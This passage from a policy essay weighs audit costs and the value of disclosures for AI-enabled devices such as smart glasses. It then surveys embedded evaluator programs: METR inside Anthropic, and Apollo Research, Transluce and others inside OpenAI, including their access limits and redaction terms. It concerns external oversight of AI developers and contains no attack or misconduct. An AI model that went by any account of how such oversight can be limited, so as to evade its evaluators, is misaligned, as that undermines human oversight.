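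Reviews cost more per device for small companies than for large ones. At an assumed $2,000 a day, a review as long as NCC Group's 115 person-days on Private Processing would cost $230,000. That is about three cents for each of the seven million pairs of glasses Meta reportedly sold in 2025, but $23 per device for a startup that sells 10,000 wristbands. Monthly reviews of that length would keep about six people busy all year. Requiring a full audit of every update could therefore entrench the largest companies. A sensible rule would have small makers disclose items that are cheap to provide, such as version numbers and prompt dates, and reserve full reviews for popular devices and for changes to sensors or guardrails.

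The remaining objection is that hardly anyone reads disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement. A company might also bury a revealing sentence in hundreds of pages and later claim that it had told everybody.

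This is a strong argument against longer privacy notices but a weaker one against the disclosures needed here, because a few expert readers can be enough, as they were for Apple's instruction files and xAI's published prompts. Software can also read a log of firmware versions without the owner's help, so companies should publish in a format that computers can search and compare, with a short explanation for everyone else.

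### Evaluators inside AI companies

Confidential audits answer several of these objections, and AI developers have recently begun to allow unusually deep ones. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

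The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They had read a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data, which gave them a much stronger basis for disagreeing publicly than outsiders would have had.

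Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The agreement allowed them to say so, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. That right matters because an audit with undisclosed gaps would look more complete than it was.

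On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of partners but considers Altman's promise unmet.

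Two of the evaluators describe the terms in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

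Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

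None of these announcements mentions a device. OpenAI's assessors are examining models, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use, but not the camera and microphones of the company's planned speaker. METR's work at Anthropic does not cover the instructions Amazon gives Alexa+, even though Alexa+ uses Claude.

A device maker could nevertheless copy the arrangement, and its auditors would have an easier task in one respect. Much of the evidence about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic was too sensitive to publish and open to several interpretations. An auditor who had read the firmware for a pair of glasses could state, without revealing any code, that a particular version had no way to run the camera with the light off. If the auditor also published that version's hash, owners could check whether the finding applied to their own glasses.

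The arrangement would need rules that do not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Checking a recording light should cost a tiny fraction of that, but the auditors would have to return whenever an update changed the code they had approved.
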